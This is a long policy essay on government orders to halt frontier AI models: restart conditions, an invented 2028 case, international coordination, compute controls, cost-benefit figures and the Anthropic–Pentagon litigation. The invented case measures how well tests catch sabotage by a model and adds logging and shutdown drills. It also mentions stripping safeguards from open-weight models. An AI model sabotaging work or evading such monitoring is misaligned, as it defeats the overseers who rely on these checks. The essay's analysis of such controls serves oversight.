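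Restart conditions for AI should therefore describe work and results that outsiders can check. "Prove that the model is safe" and "wait until the government has secured its own systems" would not qualify, because a developer couldn't meet either one. The conditions should also match the reason for the stop, or officials could keep adding unrelated demands. The authority also needs a deadline to reply. The FDA must reply within 30 days of a complete response, but the hold stays in place until it does. Ten days would be more suitable for a frontier model.

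### One order from referral to restart

Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring large developers to measure how often their tests catch sabotage by a model. The law lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model if the developer hasn't done so. The invented case below uses the untested model from the discussion of the bills.

| Date in 2028 | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
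| 6 March | Referral | A verifier reports that staff have used a new model for two months without ever measuring how well the sabotage tests work. |
| 7 March | Notice | The Commerce Department gives the developer 48 hours to send the measurement. The developer must preserve its records and leave the weights where they are. |
| 9 March | Finding and provisional order | The developer sends only ordinary test scores. The Secretary signs a written finding, lists draft restart conditions and suspends most internal use for 30 days. Isolated safety testing may continue. |
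| 11 March | Shutdown | The last agents save their work and stop. The verifier confirms this from data centre records. |
| 14 March | Publication | The department publishes the order without sensitive test details. |
| 15 March | Challenge | The developer asks a hearing officer to suspend the order. The department has five days to reply. |
| 22 March | First ruling | The officer upholds the order because the measurement doesn't exist, but allows staff to use the model to repair security flaws if a person checks every change. |
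| 24 March | Court | The developer asks a federal judge for an injunction. The judge refuses on 31 March. |
| 7 April | Final order | After a full hearing, the Secretary issues a 60-day order with four restart conditions. |
| 28 April | Complete response | The developer says it has met all four conditions, and outside testers begin checking. |
| 8 May | Refusal | The tests catch only 46 of 60 sabotage attempts. The department explains in writing what fell short. |
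| 19 May | Second attempt | With new sabotage attempts, the improved tests catch 55 of 60. |
| 22 May | Partial restart | The developer may use the model with a tenth of the earlier computing power for two weeks. |
| 5 June | Full restart | The verifier finds no gaps in the logs, and the Secretary lifts the order a day before it would lapse. |

The four restart conditions are:

1. The developer's tests catch at least 54 of 60 sabotage attempts and wrongly flag no more than five of 100 harmless sessions. Outsiders produce the attempts with models they have trained to commit sabotage, and keep them secret until the test.
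2. The developer's logs account for at least 99% of the computing time the model uses, according to the data centre's own records.
3. Staff re-examine every change the model made to security and monitoring systems during the two months. Outsiders then check 200 of these changes at random and find no serious problem that staff missed.
4. Staff can stop every running copy of the model within 15 minutes in an unannounced drill.

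Without the limit on false alarms, the developer could meet the first condition by flagging every session. If the 60 attempts are reasonably independent, catching 54 means the tests' true detection rate for attempts like these is probably between 80% and 95%. A model that had started to misbehave without being trained to might be harder to catch, but the result would still supply the evidence whose absence justified the order. For the third condition, if outsiders found no serious problems in a sample of 200 changes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all the changes contained a serious problem they could recognise.

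The developer loses most internal use for a little over 12 weeks. It spends the first seven preparing its first complete response. The legal challenges run at the same time and add no delay, so the developer could have shortened the stop mainly by starting the measurement earlier.

In an emergency, the stop could come before the written finding and the first hearing. If the verifier had reported on 6 March that the model was attacking outside systems, the Secretary could have ordered a stop by telephone that day, sent the written finding by 8 March and held the first hearing within a week. The developer would also have had to explain why the attack happened and show that outsiders could no longer reproduce it, which could take much longer than measuring a test.

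## Can one country's stop order work if others carry on?

The Commerce Secretary in the invented case could suspend an American developer's model for 12 weeks, but would have no power over a developer in Beijing. Critics of national stop orders argue that a foreign rival would use those weeks to catch up. They say the same dangerous abilities would be developed anyway, perhaps by a company that has weaker safeguards and that American officials could neither inspect nor stop.

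### Why AI may be harder to police than nuclear weapons

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that no single country can constrain the development of more capable AI, mainly because nobody can verify what other countries are doing. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US Department of Energy official, accepts that a government can regulate how people use AI within its borders.

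Nuclear weapons require large plants that inspectors can visit and rare materials they can count. Satellites and seismic sensors can also pick up signs of the work. Biological weapons are harder to detect, since a good laboratory may be enough to make them. But companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and large trials or vaccination campaigns leave traces. Koonin finds no equivalent for AI. Researchers publish the main methods, the chips are on general sale, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather.

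Countries would also have strong reasons to cheat. Koonin points to climate agreements, which governments signed and later left or quietly weakened. A country that fell behind in AI would lose military power as well as money. He expects democracies to comply openly, but thinks outsiders would be unable to tell whether authoritarian states were complying. He also doubts that any government could sustain a halt for long when AI helps doctors, farmers and programmers. He considers regulation that slows only Western developers to be "strategic abdication" presented as precaution.

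Test results from July strengthen the objection. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards. If a long American halt gave the lead to models like this one, the public could end up less safe.

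### What a stop prevents even if nobody follows

Koonin's argument is strongest against the idea that one country can keep a dangerous ability out of the world. Many stop orders would have a smaller aim. An order halting OpenAI's tests on 8 July would have spared Hugging Face most of the attack, whatever Chinese developers were doing that week. An order to a company with poor security could prevent the theft of its weights. In both cases the danger comes from one company's conduct, and a rival abroad doesn't recreate it just by continuing its own work.

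A stop achieves less against misuse, because the protection lasts only until criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. The research group Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. A few months' warning of this ability would give software companies time to change how they publish fixes. A similar warning would help much less against biological weapons, where new defences can take years.

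### How much of the lead would a stop use up?

Koonin writes that dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier AI, but very few have reached the frontier. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led Epoch AI's capabilities index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A US stop order could therefore have covered every company in the lead.

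Estimates from 2026 mostly fall within that range. CAISI judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and about as good at cybersecurity as one from February.

Britain's AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that leading open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October. The top open models in these tests were Chinese, though the comparisons are not strictly between countries.

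In July, some people thought America's lead had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking. But American and British government testers found it well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. That figure doesn't translate directly into time, because a few points on a hard test may represent months of work.

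The estimated lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide. Four to eight months seems a reasonable range for the American lead.

In the worst case for the United States, all its developers would stop completely while Chinese developers continued at the same speed. Each day of the halt would then shorten the US lead by one day.

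| Length of total halt | Share of a four-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as long as the controls on Fable 5 | 15% | 7% |
| 12 weeks, as in the invented case | 69% | 35% |
| 135 days, the longest first pair of orders under the July FRONTIER Act | All of it | 56% |

An actual order would normally set the country back much less. If it covered one company, the lead would pass to another American developer that was at most a few months behind. Lutnick's order in June also left Anthropic's American staff free to continue their research. The objection becomes serious when a halt covers the whole industry and lasts for months.

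Chinese developers may also slow down when the leaders do. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Smaller developers can make up some of the difference through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get close to American performance with far less computing power, according to the Brookings Institution, cited in Just Security. An order that took the best American models offline would deprive these companies of new outputs to learn from, but an order covering only internal use would not.

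### Would stopping first help to get an agreement?

In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Less than three years later, both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. But the treaty did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Nixon was giving up weapons of doubtful military value, so he sacrificed much less than a country would by stopping frontier AI development.

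A long, unconditional American halt would give China something it might otherwise have made concessions to get. But a government that can't legally stop its own developers has little to offer in a negotiation, because it couldn't keep a promise to halt. Even people who oppose a unilateral halt therefore have a reason to want their government to have the legal power to stop developers. Short orders with published restart conditions might also help by showing other governments that the United States already applies the standards it wants them to accept.

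Such a demonstration could matter in Beijing. The research company Omdia believes China sees American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to secure an advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. The suspicion is understandable, since freezing everyone at their current level would preserve the American lead.

### Control through computing power

A government that controls something its rivals need has leverage over them. Frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies design nearly all of them. At the end of 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford University figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States controlled about 74% of high-end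 capacity and China 14%.

Governments can intervene at several points in the AI supply chain. They can tell chip makers which buyers to refuse. They can require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to identify large customers and cut them off during a halt. They can also inspect data centres, the largest of which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that they would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. But Chinese developers have tried to get around the controls by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes. They have also stayed within months of the frontier while China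 had less than a fifth of America's high-end capacity. Chip controls therefore seem to slow a rival without stopping it.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to combine many such controls into a "Compute Pause Button". It would prevent anyone, anywhere, from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The plan has three parts:

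- Chip makers would build technical limits into the hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a licence to keep working, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or refuse to run a model that nobody has approved.
- Governments would make chips traceable by monitoring key materials, keeping a global register and recording each change of owner. Sellers and cloud providers would have to know who their customers were.
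- Regulators would limit exports and the number of advanced chips that factories may produce.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation. A legislature decides what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for anyone who underpaid. Similarly, governments would agree on a limit, chips and sellers would block most breaches, and inspectors would search for the rest.

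If chips needed a new licence every month, for example, governments could pause large training runs by not renewing the licences. That would work only on chips built with the feature, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready for use. China would also be unlikely to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Whichever country or body controlled the licences would have great power over everyone else's economy, so countries would need to reach a political agreement before the technology could be of much use.

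### What the controls would catch and miss

Koonin is right that no one can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing. But a frontier training run needs far more than the credit card and cloud account he mentions, and its size makes it easier to find.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals for closer checks on any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15, so a cluster at that threshold would need roughly 100,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, it would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days, longer than the American lead.

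Better algorithms weaken this protection. If new methods needed only a third of the operations to produce the same abilities, the hidden cluster could finish in about 97 days. The developer might also stay under the limit, as Anthropic's smaller 2026 models would have done with a limit of 10^26 operations.

| Activity | Would controls on computing power catch it? |
|---|---|
| Building a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips | Very probably, through chip sales, construction and electricity use |
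| A very large training run on rented chips | Probably, if cloud providers check and report their customers |
| The same run on smuggled chips | Perhaps, if the register shows that chips are missing |
| The same run on Chinese-made chips | Only with China's cooperation or good intelligence |
| A smaller run that uses better methods | No, if it stays below the limit |
| Using a finished model for AI research | No, unless the rules also limit how companies run models |
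| Copying weights that are already public | No |

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit to keep up with better methods. If a new model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests but had used half the computing power, the experts could lower the limit accordingly. But they would need the true figures from developers, and a country that secretly found a better method would have no reason to share it.

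The controls therefore suit a halt of several months to the largest training runs. They are much weaker as a permanent barrier and would do little about an untested model that a company already uses internally.

### Inspectors, a treaty or a small group of states

Some international proposals would create a body that checks compliance, others a treaty that makes everyone stop together, and others a club of leading countries that acts first.

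An inspectorate could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. For AI, inspectors would count chips, visit data centres and check the centres' records against what governments had declared. The IAEA can't shut down a reactor, but its board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency built the same way would supply evidence but leave any stop order to national governments.

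Evidence of what other countries are doing would be useful even on its own, because a country that fears being the only one to stop needs that information. Inspectors who looked closely enough to be sure might also learn valuable secrets, so governments would probably restrict them to chip counts and computing records at first. Those checks would miss much of what happens after training.

A country that fears stopping alone can join a treaty that takes effect only once enough others have joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, after 65 countries had ratified it. By contrast, the treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries. These include the United States and China, which haven't ratified it, and the treaty still isn't in force 30 years after it opened for signature.

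An AI treaty could take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's high-end computing power, rather than once a set number of countries join. By the Federal Reserve's figures, 86% of that capacity is outside China, so a 90% threshold would require both China and the United States to join. Neither would then have to stop while the other continued, but either could block the treaty indefinitely by staying out. The treaty should leave existing national powers in place. Otherwise, a government might have to wait for China to join before halting a dangerous model at home.

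A small group could act much sooner. Koonin describes two rival versions from Hoover colleagues. Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to move rapidly towards détente, built on AI arms control. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and others propose a coalition that would assess threats and develop countermeasures in partnership with companies. Ferguson's version includes the two countries that matter most, but they would have to verify each other's compliance. The coalition could start without China, but it would do more to prepare its members for dangerous AI than to stop anyone from building it.

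Koonin prefers narrow agreements, such as bans on AI that designs biological weapons or enables attacks on nuclear command systems. Countries give up little by accepting these bans, so they have less reason to cheat. But one general-purpose model may be able to help with both a vaccine and a weapon, and a ban on using AI for weapons doesn't settle whether the model's developer may train or release it.

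An inspectorate that monitors the largest data centres seems the most useful of these to build first, because a treaty or a deal between the leading states would need one anyway. For the next few years, national authorities will probably remain the only bodies able to order a stop.

### Where governments stand

No government has publicly agreed to stop if others do. In September 2026, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* reported that the United States and China were still racing to develop more powerful models while expressing concern about the risks.

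Britain has offered to broker an agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" that the compact would have. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

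The guardrail on intervention comes closest to a power to halt development, but the announcement doesn't specify who would intervene, what evidence they would need, or whether one country could object to another's decision. Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would therefore begin negotiations without the power to stop a frontier developer at home.

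Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

China's public position combines concern about losing control of AI with suspicion of American motives. Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was more conciliatory the next day, calling for stronger safeguards to keep AI under control and for the United Nations to be the main channel, according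 to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). China had just published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

Beijing would openly oppose a club of American allies. In November a journalist asked about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry replied that countries shouldn't divide along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) adds that Beijing was still talking to Washington about a possible summit.

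On 8 December a Bloomberg journalist asked Mao whether China would support a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had said he opposed a pause by American companies alone, but that everyone should act if a truly global and verifiable pause that included China became possible. Mao neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a pause. She said China had noted the remarks and supported in-depth discussions on AI safety at the United Nations and elsewhere, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026).

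## What can a stop order cost, and how could the power be abused?

A national official with the power to stop a frontier developer could stop a safe model by mistake or let a dangerous one continue. The official could also use safety as a pretext to hurt a company the government dislikes.

### What the June suspension cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what Anthropic or its customers lost while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. Any estimate would be unreliable, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and there was little normal business to compare with. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. That difference may hardly matter for drafting a letter, but it may determine whether a customer can find a subtle flaw in a large program.

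Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, so customers had almost no warning. MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* suggests that the suspension also weakened Anthropic's position against rivals, because a business choosing a supplier in late June saw OpenAI launch on schedule while Anthropic was still recovering. That comparison overstates OpenAI's advantage, since its launch was only a restricted preview. MarketScale adds that the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up, though 18 days reduced the American lead only slightly.

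Nobody has counted the software flaws that defenders would have found in those 18 days either. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, said the kind of information Amazon's researchers had obtained was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. Frazier (2026) quotes her in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If she is right, the suspension may have made computer networks slightly less safe while it lasted.

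Longer stops would also delay research. An article in Lawfare argues that innovation is cumulative, so slower progress now also slows the later work that builds on it. A 45-day stop would only postpone most of the benefits of research, but a patient who needed a new treatment during those weeks could lose the benefit for good.

A stop order can reduce safety if it blocks a model's release but leaves internal use alone. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that extra barriers to release would lengthen the time when companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine.

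### A stop in numbers

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a 45-day stop costs the developer and its customers $30 million a day, or $1.35 billion in total. Suppose also that the model might cause $100 billion of harm without the stop, and that the stop would avert half.

Stopping pays if the expected harm it averts is greater than its cost. The break-even chance of harm is therefore the cost divided by the harm the stop would avert:

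1.35 / (100 × 0.5) = 0.027, or 2.7%

An official should stop the model if they think the chance of harm is 5%, but not if they think it is 1%. The other assumptions also change the answer a lot.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| The stop lasts 18 days | 1.1% |
| The stop costs $100 million a day | 9% |
| The stop averts 90% of the harm | 1.5% |
| The stop averts 10% of the harm | 13.5% |
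| The harm would be $1 trillion | 0.27% |
| The harm would be $10 billion | 27% |
| The harm would be $1 billion | Over 100%, so stopping never pays |

For comparison, the White House put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. Many American bills and laws define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage, and a full stop would cost more than a harm of $1 billion. A cheaper measure could still be worthwhile. If extra filters cost $1 million a day for 45 days and averted half of a $1 billion harm, they would be worth the cost if the chance of that harm were above 9%.

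The break-even chance depends on the share of harm a stop would avert. If other models can do the same damage, as Anthropic's tests in June suggested, a stop might avert only 1% of it. The break-even chance would then be 135%, so stopping would never be worthwhile. The share could be much higher for a model that is attacking other companies' systems from inside its developer's own network.

Officials would rarely know the chance of harm well enough to use such a table with confidence. In the earlier invented example, a model that passed a good test had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed a weak test had a 4.5% chance. The break-even figure of 2.7% falls between them. A dangerous model also might never cause harm.

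A stop is more worthwhile if the developer can use it to test whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the missing test takes ten days, which costs the developer $300 million in lost business. As in the earlier example, the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the developer resumes work, and if it fails, the stop lasts the full 45 days. The break-even chance falls from 2.7% to about 1%, because most safe models lose only ten days. This favours orders that end as soon as the developer supplies the evidence.

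### When the harm can't be undone

In these sums, a dollar lost by a company counts the same as a dollar of harm to the public. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, 50 deaths count as $650 million, less than half the cost of the stop. An official who followed the sums would therefore let the developer continue even if 50 people were certain to die, and few would want to defend that decision.

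The calculation also stops being useful when the possible harm is enormous. If a model could destroy $100 trillion of value, roughly what the world produces in a year, the break-even chance would be 0.0027%, or about one in 37,000. No test can show that the risk is below that figure, so following the calculation would mean stopping every frontier model, repeatedly. Human extinction can't sensibly be given a dollar value, and using a larger number would only make the calculation less useful.

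AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that generative AI involves "unknown unknowns", whose probabilities nobody can estimate, and that a government certificate would give a false sense of security. This is a good argument against trusting precise risk estimates. But it applies equally to a developer's claim that its own model is safe, so it doesn't show that the developer should be free to continue.

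One response to irreversible harm is to keep options open. The Institute for Law & AI argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible has overwhelming reason to make radical efforts to preserve options. A stop usually preserves more options than it closes, but a small developer might run out of money before it could resume. For the worst harms, legislators would do better to decide in advance what evidence a developer must produce than to have an official make calculations from guesses during a crisis.

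### Would developers test less?

A developer has a reason not to run a test if it knows a bad result could halt its business. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has a 10% chance of finding a problem serious enough to bring the same 45-day stop. Even if the test is free, running it costs the developer an expected $135 million. Skipping the test is therefore more profitable unless companies face consequences for doing so.

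The incentive reverses if skipping the test can also bring a stop. If officials impose the same 45-day stop whenever they notice a skipped test, a developer does better by testing as long as the chance that they notice is above 10%. A power to stop developers for missing evidence therefore gives them a reason to keep producing evidence about danger. But developers could still choose easy tests, so an outsider has to choose at least some of the tests.

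Outside testers face similar pressure. Amazon reported a flaw in a product from a company it had invested in, and the government took the product offline the next day. Another partner might now hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak, or might tell only the developer.

Aviation offers a partial remedy. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they reported it within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly waive fines for problems that developers report promptly, and supervise a repair before resorting to a stop order when a repair is enough. It couldn't promise never to stop a model after a report, because some reported problems would be emergencies.

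There is no clear evidence that developers tested less after June. Anthropic promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and gave METR extensive access that autumn. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if a company quietly skipped a test.

### Favours and concessions

Even a company that never receives a stop order may change its behaviour to avoid one. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. It also imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", while refusing the Democrats. These cases are hypothetical, but if the rules were secret, outsiders might never learn of real ones. Some politicians in both parties already have direct financial interests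 in the AI supply chain, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*.

Officials could also demand changes to what a model says. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China's registration system for AI services began as a light requirement, but regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model followed "core socialist values". Loesel worries that American conditions could drift the same way. A government might first ask a company to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

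A developer waiting to restart a product worth $30 million a day would find such a demand hard to refuse. It might also keep the demand secret, since publicity could anger the officials who decide when the stop ends. The United States has constitutional protections and independent courts that China lacks, but those help only if someone discovers and challenges the demand.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

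The best-documented case of alleged retaliation against a frontier developer began as a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the nearly opposite option of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

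More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March.

The government relied on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government, denied the company a fair process, and violated the statute.

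Lin compared the government's stated reasons with its behaviour and concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the department had continued to negotiate a contract with the company it portrayed as a saboteur. MeriTalk notes that Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

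The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a different result under the second statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. They pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, that these had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the two sides had disagreed about using Claude in a military operation overseas. In their view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its political opinions. They also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

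On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the request was still pending, and Anthropic had defeated one designation but remained excluded under the second statute.

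The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to. The appeals court treated the government mainly as a buyer, and a buyer can usually refuse a product that doesn't do what it wants. Lin dealt with a much wider punishment that affected Anthropic's business with other companies. A stop order would also interfere with private business, so the government's victory in Washington would be of limited help in defending one.

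### Was the June order retaliation?

Four months after the designation, the same administration took Anthropic's best models offline. While they were still offline, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), which argues that the government has repeatedly singled out one company. The suspicion is stronger because Lutnick's letter gave no account of the danger and because there is evidence that other companies' models could do the same things.

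Other facts suggest that the controls were not meant to punish Anthropic. Lutnick runs a different department and used a different law. The warning came from Amazon, and an official said the government had first asked for a voluntary pause. Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, and he would probably have kept them longer if he had wanted to ruin the company. The White House also restricted OpenAI's next model, although OpenAI had signed the kind of military contract that Anthropic refused. Even in August, according to Lin, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas.

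Lin's ruling is strong evidence that some officials were willing to punish Anthropic for its criticism. But it covers decisions made in February and March, not Lutnick's motives in June. He may have been retaliating, or he may have responded clumsily to a sincere fear. If Lutnick had written down the evidence and his reasons for choosing Anthropic, a judge could have compared them with his conduct, as Lin did with Hegseth's.

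### Does a stop order restrict speech?

Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for AI models because people use them to create expressive content, such as text and images. Officials who dislike a model's output could claim that the model is unsafe. Londoño thinks the informal system of 2026 is in some ways worse than a formal licensing agency, because nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

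The legal version of this argument starts with the claim that a model's output is speech, which Barthold (2026) defends in *AI and the First Amendment*. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* adds that the public has a constitutional right to receive information. On this view, a government that blocks a model before release would restrict speech before anyone can hear it. American courts call this a prior restraint and rarely allow it.

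People who want strong AI rules also take the First Amendment problem seriously. In *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on how the law could constrain dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They would still classify limits on open release of a model or customer access to it as a prior restraint.

One reply is that AI is only partly speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026) that government control over the viewpoints people see was probably the largest danger, but that only some of what developers do when they build a chatbot is expressive. An order to stop a model from attacking other companies' computers has little to do with anyone's viewpoint.

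The reason for an order also matters. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest because the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing his message. Under that reasoning, a stop order based on stolen weights or missing sabotage tests has a better chance of being upheld than one based on the model's answers about politics. Orders covering only internal use interfere even less with the public's right to receive information, though a developer might argue that they restrict its research.

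Even if a court treated a stop order as a prior restraint, the government might be able to defend it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system because it lacked three required protections: the censor must bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the court must decide quickly. A stop order with these protections would be easier to defend than an indefinite one.

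Londoño still thinks the government should have some power over dangerous models. He wants Congress to create a system with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks, and with oversight of the regulators. In October he warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to penalise AI companies has few clear limits. His argument therefore supports a narrow statute more than it supports the status quo. Without a statute, officials fall back on export controls and supply-chain labels, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out.

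### Which safeguard prevents which abuse?

No single safeguard covers every abuse, and some that work well against one do little about another.

| Safeguard | Abuse it mainly prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons and conditions | Secret demands about content | Officials can make demands by telephone |
| Equal treatment of similar models | Favouring one company | Officials decide which models are "similar" |
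| Automatic expiry | Using a long stop as leverage | Officials may renew the order |
| Court review | Punishing critics | Judges often defer on national security |
| Congressional override | Misuse by a president whom courts won't restrain | The president can veto it |

Publishing the reasons for a stop order would help most against political concessions if the law made any unpublished condition unenforceable. A company could then ignore a private demand without breaking the order. It might still comply out of fear, so it also needs a way to fight informal pressure. Two bills, the JAWBONE Act and the Preventing AI Censorship Act, would help Americans push back when federal officials try to restrict speech, according to the R Street Institute's *Common Ground on Censorship* (2026).

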